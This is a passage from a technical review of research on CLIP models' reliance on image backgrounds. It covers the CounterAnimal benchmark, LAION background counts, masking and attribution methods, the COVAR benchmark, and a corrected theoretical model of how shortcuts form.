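| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's corpus | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet (chose CounterAnimal-I) | 15.4 | 27.7 |

On CounterAnimal-I, the ImageNet models mostly have larger drops than the CLIP models, but the CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M still has a larger drop than its ImageNet counterpart.

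Drops in accuracy are hard to compare between models with different overall accuracy, because a model that gets few animals right on any background can't drop as far. ImageNet models also have an advantage on both tests, since they trained on labelled examples of these classes, while CLIP classifies them from names like "water ouzel". A fairer comparison pairs each CLIP model with an ImageNet model that has nearly the same accuracy on the easy group, then compares their accuracy on the hard group.

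| Test | CLIP model | Easy / hard | ImageNet model | Easy / hard | Ahead on the hard group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal | ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2 / 53.2 | VGG-11 | 73.4 / 56.1 | ImageNet, by 2.9 |
| CounterAnimal | ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.0 / 70.6 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0 / 75.0 | ImageNet, by 4.4 |
| CounterAnimal | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3 / 79.9 | ConvNext-L | 89.1 / 81.5 | ImageNet, by 1.6 |
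| CounterAnimal-I | ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.7 / 53.2 | VGG-11 | 73.8 / 46.7 | CLIP, by 6.6 |
| CounterAnimal-I | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 78.9 / 63.1 | ViT-B/32 | 78.3 / 55.4 | CLIP, by 7.7 |
| CounterAnimal-I | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 88.9 / 77.1 | ConvNext-S | 88.9 / 73.9 | CLIP, by 3.2 |

VGG-11 and the ConvNexts are convolutional networks, the first from 2014 and the others much newer. With accuracy matched this way, the ranking reverses completely. The ten-point difference between the two ViT-B/16 networks on CounterAnimal is also mostly a difference in general accuracy. A VGG-11 that does as well as the LAION-2B model on the easy group is only 2.9 points ahead of it on the hard group.

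So the benchmark can't show whether CLIP or ImageNet training gives more robust models. Each kind of model looks worse on the test built from the errors of similar models, and nobody has a neutral split to compare them on.

The reversal does support the narrower claim that models of the same kind make some of the same mistakes. CLIP models not used in the selection share more of the selecting model's weak spots than ImageNet models do, and ImageNet models share the weak spots of the ResNet-50. This matters for web-learned shortcuts because a benchmark based on ImageNet models' mistakes will miss some of CLIP's.

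It's less clear that the web corpus is the reason. CLIP models also all classify photographs by matching them to the same 1,000 written names, which ImageNet models don't use. If "water snake" is a misleading name for a snake on dry land, it will lower the accuracy of every CLIP model but not of ImageNet models. Training a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors, with labelled photographs and no names, would help show whether the corpus or the names are responsible.

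Wang and colleagues also list the backgrounds that the two selecting models picked for nine of the animals. They say that the two splits capture very different spurious features, but the easy background is the same for eight of the nine animals. For example, it is earth for crocodiles and sky for vultures in both splits. The hard background is the same only for vultures and iguanas. Some of the differences in hard backgrounds are probably noise, since several backgrounds may be almost equally bad and a few photographs can decide which one ranks last.

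### Counting backgrounds in LAION-5B

Wang and colleagues checked whether the easy backgrounds are common in web data. The results above don't show this, and neither does their theorem about CLIP's training loss, because it assumes a strong correlation. They used Have I Been Trained, an online tool that searches LAION-5B for images matching a text query. For each animal, they took the 100 closest matches to its name and counted how many showed each of the two backgrounds. They left out cartoons, irrelevant or damaged pictures, and pictures with several animals or an unclear background.

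The paper's text speaks of 10 animals, but its table lists 44 of the 45. These are some of them:

| Animal | Easy background | Images | Hard background | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African hunting dog | Grass | 78 | Tree | 3 |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 52 | Human hand | 0 |
| Polar bear | Snow | 17 | Grass | 1 |
| Water snake | Water | 34 | Ground | 29 |
| Arctic fox | Snow | 23 | Grass | 26 |
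| Brambling (a finch) | Grass | 9 | Sky | 17 |
| Flamingo | Water | 1 | Sky | 0 |

The easy background is the more frequent one for 36 of the 44 animals and the less frequent one for seven, and the two are tied for minks. For vultures, the table compares grass with sky, although the benchmark's two groups are sky and tree. Sky, the easy background, appears once.

That is fair support for the idea that CLIP does better on backgrounds it saw more often. But the counts are small, and for ten of the animals the two backgrounds together account for fewer than ten images. The 100 closest matches also aren't a random sample of LAION's pictures of an animal. If the tool ranks images by CLIP similarity, the usual way to search LAION, and CLIP gives higher scores to polar bears on snow, those images will come first whether or not most of LAION's polar bears are on snow.

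The counts also predict the size of the drop poorly. African hunting dogs have a count of 78 to 3 but a drop of only 21.4 points, below the average of 30.2. Water snakes have the largest drop in the benchmark, 67.6 points, though their two backgrounds are almost equally frequent. The selecting model's average drop is 28.3 points for the seven animals whose hard background is the more frequent one, and 30.5 for the other 38. If background frequency were the main cause of the drops, these seven animals should have had small ones.

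One reason could be that the count is done separately for each animal. Grass helps a model name an animal only if it appears with that animal more often than with the alternatives. If most snakes in LAION lie on dry ground, dry ground is poor evidence for a water snake, even if many water snakes lie there too. A better check would also count backgrounds for the competing names.

### Benchmarks that start from the training captions

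Researchers had found errors like these in CLIP before CounterAnimal. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) examined a CLIP ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Its accuracy on baby pacifiers differed by 62.1 points depending on whether the picture included a baby, and its accuracy on can openers by 45.2 points depending on the can. More recently, *From What to How* (2025) also built a test set from CLIP's failures. It looked for internal components of CLIP that respond to the wrong things and found more than 220 failure cases. Some come from misleading visual cues, and others from ambiguous words ("crane"), compound names ("Egyptian cat") and text in the image. The paper reports that CLIP handles the misleading visual cues better than simple classifiers do, and does much worse with ambiguous names and text.

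Neither starts from the web corpus. No one seems to have published a benchmark that picks animals and backgrounds by how often they occur together in LAION. The closest is the work of Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, who counted pairs of words in LAION-400M's captions and made test images from them. They kept the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times and measured how strongly two words $c_1$ and $c_2$ go together by their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

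$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of captions that contain a word and $p(c_1,c_2)$ the share that contain both. The paper divides by the number of words instead of captions, which shifts every PMI by the same amount. Suppose 0.1% of 400 million captions contain "bear" and 1% contain "snow". If the words were unrelated, 4,000 captions would contain both. If 40,000 do, the PMI is $\log 10$, about 2.3. Dividing by the frequencies of the single words matters because rare pairs often consist of rare words, and CLIP is known to do worse on rare concepts.

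The first test set, GenPairs, has 200,000 generated images. Each combines an ImageNet class with one other concept, and the pairs range from ones that often appear together in captions to ones that never do. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and the image generator Flux.1-dev drew it. When asked to name the ImageNet class, a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. This must be a correlation between averages over many images, since each single answer is either right or wrong, so it doesn't mean that PMI predicts the result for any one image.

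The generator also learned from existing pictures, so it may draw unusual combinations badly. The second test set, ImageNet-Paste, avoids some of this problem by using real ImageNet photographs. Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of another thing at a random position in each photograph, covering at most a tenth of the image. They kept the photographed object the same and varied only the pasted picture. Accuracy still depended on PMI, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of ten points between the top and bottom 5%.

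Further training on such edited photographs shrank the gap on new ones to one point, but GenPairs results were almost the same as after ordinary further training. The model had probably learned to ignore small pasted pictures, which doesn't help when the unusual companion is a natural part of the scene.

Qu and Xie established the correlation in the training data before building these test sets, and they did not use any model's errors to choose the images. CounterAnimal only approaches this condition after the fact. In Qu and Xie's sets, however, the cue is usually a second object rather than the surroundings, so a low score could partly mean that CLIP named the other object instead.

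Caption counts would also work less well for animals and backgrounds. A caption for a photograph of a polar bear will often name the bear but not the snow, so counting words would miss much of the correlation in the images. Someone would have to label the images, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did to separate photographs from renditions. Sorting LAION's animal photographs by background would take about the same effort, and researchers could then use the counts to define the common and uncommon groups before any model classified a test photograph.

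## Do those errors come from the background?

Photographs taken on different backgrounds also differ in other ways, so the drop on CounterAnimal may not come from the background. Two papers from 2025 tested whether it does, using methods that each have limitations. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* cut the animals out of their surroundings, and *Concept Regions Matter* traced each wrong answer to a region of the picture.

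### What choosing by accuracy does to the drop

Sorting backgrounds by one model's accuracy creates some drop by luck alone. CounterAnimal's 13,100 photographs fall into 90 groups of about 146. If an animal has five backgrounds with 146 photographs each, and the model's true accuracy is 60% on all of them, the best measurement exceeds the worst by 2.33 standard errors on average. The expected drop is then

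$$2.33\times\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{146}}\approx 9.4\ \text{points}$$

This is a rough calculation, not a result from the CounterAnimal paper, and 9.4 points is far short of the 30.2-point average drop.

The two ViT-B/32 models that played no part in the selection had drops of about 24 points. Chance may explain part of those drops, because these models classified the same photographs as the selecting model. If one group happened to get more blurred pictures, it would be harder for all the models. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two equally accurate models' right and wrong answers on an animal's photographs, the second model should show $\rho$ times the selecting model's chance gap. For $\rho = 0.5$, that is 4.7 of the 9.4 points.

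Testing other models also can't rule out differences between the groups that are unrelated to a shortcut. Flamingos in water are mostly standing, while flamingos against the sky are flying, and *Concept Regions Matter* suggests that this difference could explain CLIP's failures on them. A bird in the sky is probably also further from the camera than one on the grass. Wang and colleagues removed the extreme cases but did not otherwise match the two groups for size, pose or partial occlusion. Their selection rule tends to label the group with the awkward poses "hard", and any model that does worse on those poses will also do worse on that group.

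### Cutting out the animal

If the background causes the drop, the drop should disappear when CLIP sees only the animal. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tests this with a procedure called OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks):

1. A segmentation model called HQES divides the photograph into regions, one for each object. A filter discards tiny or fragmented regions and those that cover most of the picture's corners and edges.
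2. For each remaining region, the program paints everything else grey, crops a square around the region and enlarges it to the full image size.
3. CLIP classifies every cut-out. The program keeps the one to which CLIP gives the highest probability for the true label, and CLIP's answer on that cut-out counts as its answer for the photograph.

| Model | Treatment of the background | Drop on full photographs | Drop with masks |
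|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | Grey, animal enlarged | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | The same, but cut-out chosen without the true label | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| AlphaCLIP ViT-L/14 | Still visible, with the mask as an extra input | 17.0 | 15.2 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | Grey, animal enlarged | About 10 | About 10 |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | Grey, animal enlarged | About 6 | About 6 |

With the cut-outs, every CLIP model the researchers tested still showed a drop of more than five points. The researchers conclude that the easy photographs may simply be easier by about 8 to 10 points.

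Using the true label in step 3 hardly affects the drop, even though it gives CLIP several attempts at each photograph. When the researchers instead chose the cut-out by the average uncertainty of five CLIP models, the drop was 8.8 points rather than 8.5. The procedure also works on Waterbirds, where the background is known to matter. It raised the worst-group accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 83.6% to 96.0%, close to the 96.7% that the model reached with the benchmark's own bird outlines.

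The AlphaCLIP result is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. AlphaCLIP takes the mask as a fourth input channel alongside red, green and blue. The mask directs the model's focus but leaves the background in the image, so a drop that persists with AlphaCLIP could still come from the background.

When everything around the animal was grey, the OpenAI model's 15.0-point drop shrank by 6.5 points, so up to about two fifths of it may come from the surroundings. Enlarging the animal also removed differences in animal size, which could explain some of that reduction. The drops for the DataComp-1B and DFN-5B models barely shrank, even though the same enlargement should have helped them. This is the best evidence that the hard photographs are hard for reasons other than the background.

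Segmentation also has limits. A cut-out of a swimming sea lion still shows only a head, and HQES may draw a worse outline around a brown snake on brown soil than around the same snake in clear water. The background causes the error with the snake, through camouflage rather than a learned association.

### Tracing a wrong answer to a region

*Concept Regions Matter* leaves the photographs as they are and estimates which part of each one produced the answer. Its method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), works on CLIP models with transformer image encoders. For the ViT-B/16, the steps are:

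1. The encoder cuts the image into 196 patches and computes a vector for each. A clustering algorithm (k-means) groups patches with similar vectors, so that a picture of a bird in a stream might yield clusters for water, bird and bank. The paper's illustrations use seven clusters.
2. A transformer builds its image vector in a summary token, which collects information from the patches according to attention weights. For one cluster at a time, the program sets the attention scores of its patches to minus infinity in every layer. Their weights become zero and the summary token receives nothing from them.
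3. The program measures how far the similarity to a text prompt falls. With $s$ for the original similarity and $s_k$ for the similarity without cluster $k$, the cluster's importance is

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

4. Each patch gets the importance of its cluster, which gives a heat map of the image.

Suppose the similarity to "water ouzel" is 0.27 for the full picture, 0.24 without the water, 0.25 without the bird and 0.27 without the bank. The water's importance is then 60%, the bird's 40% and the bank's zero.

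To sort errors, the researchers compute the heat map for the wrong name CLIP chose. Another tool, GroundedSAM, outlines the foreground, and an error counts as background-driven if the heat map overlaps more with the background than with the foreground. For foreground-driven errors, the researchers use GPT-4o to check whether the true and chosen categories look alike, as a siamang and a chimpanzee do. If they do, the error counts as a fine-grained confusion.

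The heat maps seem to mark regions that matter. When the researchers gradually replaced the highest-ranked pixels of ImageNet photographs with noise, accuracy averaged 18%, compared with 25% for the next best method. A lower average means the method found the decisive pixels sooner. GroundedSAM's outlines overlapped by 93% with reference outlines on 12,419 images.

### Background-driven errors on CounterAnimal

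On CounterAnimal, the CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The method labelled 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard photographs as background-driven. These must be percentages of the errors, not of all photographs, because elsewhere in the paper the error types add up to more than the overall error rate. In one case they total 68.8%, although the model misclassified only 37.7% of the images.

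Background-driven errors occur on 2.0% of the photographs in the easy group and 3.4% of those in the hard group. They are about 70% more frequent in the hard group, even though they make up nearly equal percentages of the errors in each group. But this increase accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy, about a tenth.

Most of the other errors are confusions between similar-looking categories, which account for 60.4% of errors on CounterAnimal and 46.6% on ImageNet. Background-driven errors are a smaller share on CounterAnimal (6.7%) than on ImageNet (9.1%), although Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to expose reliance on backgrounds. One reason may be that CounterAnimal contains only animals, many of which have close relatives among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

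### COVAR: the same objects on new backgrounds

The CCI researchers then built COVAR (Controlled Variants), a benchmark that changes the background and leaves the object alone. It starts with 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras, slugs, submarines and studio couches. The researchers used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track, a savanna and a living room, which gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 altered copies of each: four at smaller scales, two from new viewpoints, two flips, a shift, a crop and a rotation. This brought the total to 396,000 images.

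Changing only the background lowered the ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points from its level on the original photographs. Accuracy barely changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. For water ouzels, the name may be a cause as well as the habitat, and the same may be true for water snakes.

Some of the errors come from the background. CLIP tended to label objects on railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train", whatever they were. It called an elephant on the tracks a freight car once the elephant was small enough in the image. It also called a barn spider on a beach a crab.

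The share of errors that CCI labels background-driven rose from 6.7% on CounterAnimal to 15.6% on the images with new backgrounds. The table gives the results for the same ViT-B/16, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Images | Accuracy | Background-driven, share of errors | Fine-grained, share of errors | Background-driven, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43.7% | 7.5% |
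| Also cropped | 54.8% | 13.1% | 48.0% | 5.9% |
| Also upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Also from a new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 31.3% | 12.4% |
| Also smaller | 25.0% | 33.9% | 23.7% | 25.4% |

A new viewpoint and a smaller object lower accuracy by about the same amount, but only the smaller object sharply increases the share of background-driven errors. When an animal fills less of the frame, the image contains less detail about the animal and more background, so a shortcut that does little harm in a close-up can determine CLIP's answer in a distant shot. If CounterAnimal's hard photographs tend to show smaller animals, part of their difficulty could come from size and background together.

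On the smaller objects, this model makes more background-driven errors than fine-grained confusions, although the paper states that fine-grained confusions remain the main source of error in every version of the images. The smallest objects are also an extreme test, because the researchers enlarged the canvas up to eight times around the original image. If that factor applies to both width and height, a photograph that filled the frame shrinks to 28 pixels across, less than two of the model's patches.

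### Errors that attribution would miss

CCI looks for the region that supports the wrong answer. But a background can also cause an error by failing to support the right one. Suppose that CLIP's similarity to a name is the sum of a part from the animal and a part from the scene:

| | "Water snake" | "King snake" |
|---|---|---|
| From the snake | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| From water | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| From dry ground | 0.08 | 0.08 |
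| Total on water | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Total on dry ground | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On water, the model correctly answers "water snake". On dry ground, it answers "king snake", and the heat map for that name will mostly mark the snake, which supplies 0.16 of the 0.24. CCI would classify the error as foreground-driven, and GPT-4o would classify it as a fine-grained confusion because both answers are snakes. But the snake is the same in both pictures, and the answer changed only because the water was removed. The shortcut helped the model on the easy photograph, the one with water, where there was no error to analyse. *Concept Regions Matter* includes a similar example, in which CLIP correctly names a water ouzel and the heat map marks the water around it.

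There is some evidence that the similarities really do add up in roughly this way. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted everyday objects onto photographs of scenes to make 300,000 composites. They compared the vector $v_{ab}$ of each composite with the sum of the vectors of the object alone, $v_a$, and the scene alone, $v_b$:

$$S=\frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{ab}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}$$

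A score of 1 would mean that the composite's vector points exactly along the sum. With ViT-B/16 encoders, the average score was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for networks trained on ImageNet labels and 0.66 for DINOv2, which was trained on images without text. But CLIP's image vectors all lie in a fairly narrow cone, which raises the score for any images. If every two unrelated images had a similarity of 0.5, an image unrelated to both parts would score $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. So the sum is a fair approximation of CLIP's vector for the composite, but it leaves out a good deal of that vector.

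COVAR gives a rough idea of how many background-driven errors CCI might miss. Accuracy fell by 23.8 points when only the background was supposed to have changed, so at least 23.8% of the images went from right to wrong. CCI labels 7.5% of the images as background-driven errors. Even if all of those images were classified correctly before the change, at least 16.3% of the images became errors that CCI attributes to the foreground.

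One explanation is that these objects were harder to recognize without their usual background. CCI would then be underestimating the background's effect by a factor of three or more, and its estimate of a tenth for CounterAnimal would be too low.

The other explanation is that Emu2 damaged the objects. The researchers instructed it to edit only the background, but image generators often alter details outside the region they are asked to change. A change to a slug's texture or a bird's bill would then lower accuracy regardless of the background. In this case CCI could be right about CounterAnimal, and COVAR would overstate how much backgrounds matter.

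Some COVAR images could help decide between the two explanations. The dataset's 20 settings include a savanna, a calm ocean and a snowy landscape, so some of the edited zebras, sharks and polar bears are still in a typical habitat. If accuracy also falls on those images, editing is probably the cause. If it falls only in the unfamiliar settings, the loss of the usual background is the more likely cause.

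The way the researchers sort errors may also undercount background-driven errors. They prompt GroundedSAM with the class name and the words "foreground objects", so distracting objects count as foreground. CounterAnimal's hard background for dung beetles is a human hand, which GroundedSAM may well include in the foreground.

The researchers also measure overlap by intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. For example, an image might have 46 object patches and 150 background patches, and a heat map might mark 20 of the object patches and 30 of the background patches. Most of the marked area is background, but the overlap is 30/170, or 18%, with the background and 20/76, or 26%, with the object, so the error counts as foreground-driven. If the researchers applied the measure this way, it would favour foreground-driven errors whenever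 the object is much smaller than its surroundings.

The results from cutting out the animal don't have these problems. A grey background doesn't support any name, so a model that relied on water to name water snakes would lose that help on the easy photographs, and the drop would shrink. The drop shrank by 6.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, far more than the 1.4 points that CCI attributes to the background in the smaller ViT-B/16. It barely shrank for the DataComp-1B and DFN-5B models, which suggests that losing a helpful background doesn't have a large effect on those two.

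### An audit of CLIP's internal components

CounterAnimal and COVAR both begin with the background as the suspected cause. *From What to How* instead searched CLIP's internal features for any that contribute to wrong matches, whatever their subject. The audit used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image vector $x$ as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

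Here $v_i$ is the direction of component $i$, $a_i$ is its strength in this image, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the network does not reproduce. The dictionary had 30,000 components, and at most 64 were active for any image. Many correspond to things a person can name, such as clip art, a watermark or a car maker's logo.

The researchers estimated how much each component contributes to an image's similarity $y$ with a prompt. Their measure, $R_i = a_i\,\partial y/\partial a_i$, approximates how far the similarity would fall if the component were switched off. For each ImageNet class, they computed the mean and standard deviation of each component's contribution over about 200 photographs of the class. They then took photographs of other things that scored highly for the class name and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above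 its mean for the class. They inspected the flagged components by hand.

The audit's 220-odd failure cases, all found in a ViT-B/16, divide as follows:

| Kind of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Compound names, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Misleading visual cues | 57 |
| Text in the image | 21 |

Only about a quarter of the cases are spurious correlations in the usual sense, and even there the misleading cue can be a companion object rather than the background. Two thirds come from the wording of the class names. These counts don't show how often each kind of failure occurs in practice, since one case may affect thousands of photographs and another a dozen. They also depend on ImageNet's class names, many of which are compounds.

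The audit would also miss lost support, because it flags only components that contribute more than expected to a wrong name. Researchers could reverse it by taking misclassified photographs of a class and flagging the components that contribute much less to the right name than they usually do. If the flagged components for water snakes on dry ground represented water, that would be direct evidence of a shortcut behind a "fine-grained" error.

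### CounterAnimal with controlled pairs

Natural photographs rarely come in pairs that differ only in the background, and newer work that uses CounterAnimal has had to work around this. *SwordBench* evaluates ways of removing a concept from an image vector $h$ by subtracting its component along a concept direction $v$, which gives $h-(v\cdot h)\,v$. It tests whether the removal succeeds only on synthetic pairs, which show the same image with and without the concept. CounterAnimal is used for two secondary tests, whether the direction detects the concept and whether removing it harms predictions on images that lack it. The predictions come from small classifiers trained on the image vectors, so the results don't apply directly to zero-shot CLIP.

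Zaazou and Thomas use controlled pairs for training instead of testing. They paste a cut-out bird onto many random scenes and average the image encoder's vectors for these composites, which should cancel most of what is specific to any one scene. They then fine-tune the encoder to bring the vector for each composite close to that average. They test whether the model can tell similar birds apart in unedited CounterAnimal photographs, comparing bramblings with bulbuls and ptarmigans with prairie chickens. For each comparison, the photographs fall into four groups by species and background, as in Waterbirds.

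After this training, SigLIP 2's zero-shot worst-group accuracy on bramblings and bulbuls rose from 36.3% to 56.7%. The encoder had learned to ignore scenery on artificial composites, so the gain on real photographs suggests that the background caused a good part of the errors. The training could also have improved the encoder's recognition of birds in general, because the cut-outs came from CUB. Zaazou and Thomas checked for this by training a control model on the same composites with ordinary class labels, and it did worse than theirs. But that comparison used classifiers trained on photographs in which background and species always agreed, so it measures resistance to a new shortcut more than the removal of one learned from the web.

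## How do patterns in web data become shortcuts in CLIP?

How much CLIP learns to rely on a cue, such as the snow around polar bears, depends on how reliably snow goes with the caption, how prominent it is next to the bear, and how much information the captions contain about the bear. Two papers analyze this with nearly the same mathematical model but reach different conclusions about whether CLIP's training method protects against shortcuts.

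### A model with one object feature and one background feature

Wang and colleagues describe each photograph by two numbers. In terms of the bears, let $y=+1$ stand for a polar bear and $y=-1$ for a brown bear, in equal numbers, and let $a=+1$ stand for snow and $a=-1$ for grass. The object feature $z_1$ measures how much the animal looks like a polar bear, and the background feature $z_2$ measures how snowy the scene looks:

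$$z_1 = y + \sigma\varepsilon_1,\qquad z_2=\mu a+\tau\varepsilon_2$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are standard normal noise, and $p$ is again the probability that the background agrees with the animal ($a=y$). The parameter $\sigma$ sets how much individual bears differ in appearance, and $\tau$ sets how much scenes of the same kind differ. The background has strength $\mu$ relative to the object, whose strength is 1. For example, $\mu$ would be small for a bear that fills the frame and large for a distant bear in a wide snowfield.

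The caption encodes the same two numbers differently. Both encoders are linear, so each one only multiplies its input by a matrix. A simplified loss replaces CLIP's softmax. It is the average similarity of the wrong pairs minus that of the true pairs, plus a penalty on large weights.

1. Write $M$ for the product of the two encoders' matrices. The similarity of image $x_i$ and caption $t_j$ is then $s_{ij}=x_i^\top M\,t_j$.
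2. Let $S$ be the average of $x_i t_i^\top$ over the true pairs minus the average of $x_i t_j^\top$ over the wrong pairs. The loss becomes $-\langle M,S\rangle+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2$, where $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty.
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives $M=S/\rho$.

$S$ is the cross-covariance of images and captions, a table of how strongly each image feature goes along with each caption feature. In this model, then, training copies the correlations of the corpus into the encoders. With many training pairs the noise averages out, and an image with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$ have a similarity proportional to $z^\top C z'$, where

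$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1+\sigma^2 & \mu(2p-1)\\ \mu(2p-1) & \mu^2+\tau^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entry produces the shortcut. It is the average of $y\cdot\mu a$. Since $ya$ equals +1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, this average is $\mu(2p-1)$.

A prompt such as "A photo of a polar bear." names no background, so its features are $(1,0)$, and those of the brown bear prompt are $(-1,0)$. For a photograph of a polar bear, half the difference between the two similarities is, up to the constant factor,

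$$m=(1+\sigma^2)\,z_1+\mu(2p-1)\,z_2$$

The model answers "polar bear" when $m$ is above zero.

### When the background outweighs the object

On snow, $z_2$ averages $+\mu$ and helps. On grass it averages $-\mu$, and the mean margin of the conflicting image is

$$1+\sigma^2-\mu^2(2p-1)$$

The model therefore gets most polar bears on grass wrong when $\mu^2(2p-1)>1+\sigma^2$. The background's strength, $\mu$, is squared because it counts once in training, where a more prominent background produces a larger covariance, and again in the test photograph.

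The table assumes that 95% of the bears stand on their usual background ($p=0.95$), that $\sigma=1$, and that all scenes of the same kind look alike ($\tau=0$). The last column uses the formula that Wang and colleagues print.

| Background strength $\mu$ | Usual background | Conflicting background | Conflicting, printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| 1 | 92.6% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
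| 1.5 | 97.8% | 49.5% | 53.0% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 21.2% | 34.5% |

When the background is stronger, a weaker correlation is enough to make the model fail on most conflicting images. At $\mu=1.5$, $p$ must be above about 0.94, but at $\mu=2$, 0.75 is enough.

### An error in the printed theorem

The theorem in the paper has $2\mu p-1$ where the stated model gives $\mu(2p-1)$, and the two agree only at $\mu=1$. At $p=1/2$ the background carries no information about the animal, so the entry must be zero, but the printed term is $\mu-1$, which would let CLIP learn a shortcut from a corpus with no correlation between background and animal. Wang and colleagues took the underlying lemma from an earlier paper that fixes $\mu$ at 1, where the term is $2p-1$, which probably explains the error. Their proof also gives the conflicting background an average of $-1$ instead of $-\mu$.

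The conclusion still holds after both corrections. The theorem assumes that $p$ is close to 1 and that $\mu\ge 1+\sigma^2/2$. Squaring the second assumption gives $\mu^2\ge 1+\sigma^2+\sigma^4/4$, so the corrected mean margin is at most about $-\sigma^4/4$, which is negative. In the corrected model, the weaker assumption $\mu>\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ is enough. With $\sigma=1$, this lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 1.41. The table shows that the printed formula understates the damage when the background is strong.

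Wang and colleagues also conclude that the CLIP objective gives no more robustness than ordinary supervised training on labels. The theorem doesn't include a supervised model, so only their experiments can support this comparison.

### Why the same model can favour CLIP

The earlier paper, *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), uses the same loss and the same two features, and does include a supervised classifier. With $\sigma=1$ and a nearly perfect correlation in the training data, the supervised classifier gets at most a third of the conflicting images right, which is worse than guessing, while CLIP gets 69% right. On a test set with random backgrounds, where no method could exceed 85%, CLIP reaches at least 81% and the supervised classifier at most two thirds.

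The two papers assume different background strengths, and neither assumption is a finding about web photographs. Xue and colleagues fix $\mu=1$, which makes the mean margin on a conflicting image $2+\sigma^2-2p$. This is positive for every $p$, so CLIP's accuracy on conflicting images can't fall below 50%. Wang and colleagues assume a background strong enough to make the margin negative.

CLIP's advantage in this model comes from the term $\sigma^2$. The loss pushes an image away from the captions of all other images, even images of the same kind of animal. To match a photograph of a thin, wet polar bear to its own caption rather than the caption of a fat, dry one, CLIP has to represent how bears differ. It therefore gives more weight to features that vary a lot within a class. A supervised classifier's loss doesn't reward representing these differences, and the classifier gives more weight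 to a background that looks the same in every image.

This only works if the captions mention the differences. If a share $\pi$ of the captions describe the individual bear and the rest only name the species, the weight of the object feature falls from $1+\sigma^2$ to $1+\pi\sigma^2$. (Xue and colleagues print $\pi^2$, but their stated model gives $\pi$. The direction of the effect is the same.) With $\mu=1$, $\sigma=1$ and $p$ close to 1, accuracy on conflicting images is 69% if every caption is detailed, 63% if half are, and 50% if none are. Describing the background in more detail doesn't help, because the shortcut comes from the covariance between the snow in the image and the bear in the caption, which is the same whether or not the caption also mentions snow.

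Neither paper writes down the case with both a strong background and sparse captions, but it follows directly. The mean margin on a conflicting image is

$$1+\pi\sigma^2-\mu^2(2p-1)$$

When the captions give only the species and $p$ is close to 1, even a background slightly stronger than the object is enough to mislead the model.

Xue and colleagues have another argument, which does allow strong backgrounds. Photographs of trees usually show green leaves, but a photograph of a wolf in winter may have a bare tree behind it. If the caption mentions the tree, CLIP learns that trees need not be green. A classifier trained only on the label "wolf" learns nothing about trees from that photograph. In their second model, which has many classes, side features like this tree appear in other classes' photographs at a fraction $\beta$ of their full strength. If a misleading feature is ten times as strong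 as the object and $\beta=1/3$, the supervised classifier's accuracy stays at or below 60%, while CLIP classifies everything correctly once there are about 3,600 classes. With 10,000 classes, CLIP's accuracy is at most 50% if the captions mention fewer than 36% of the side features. Wang and colleagues' model has only two classes, so it leaves out this benefit.

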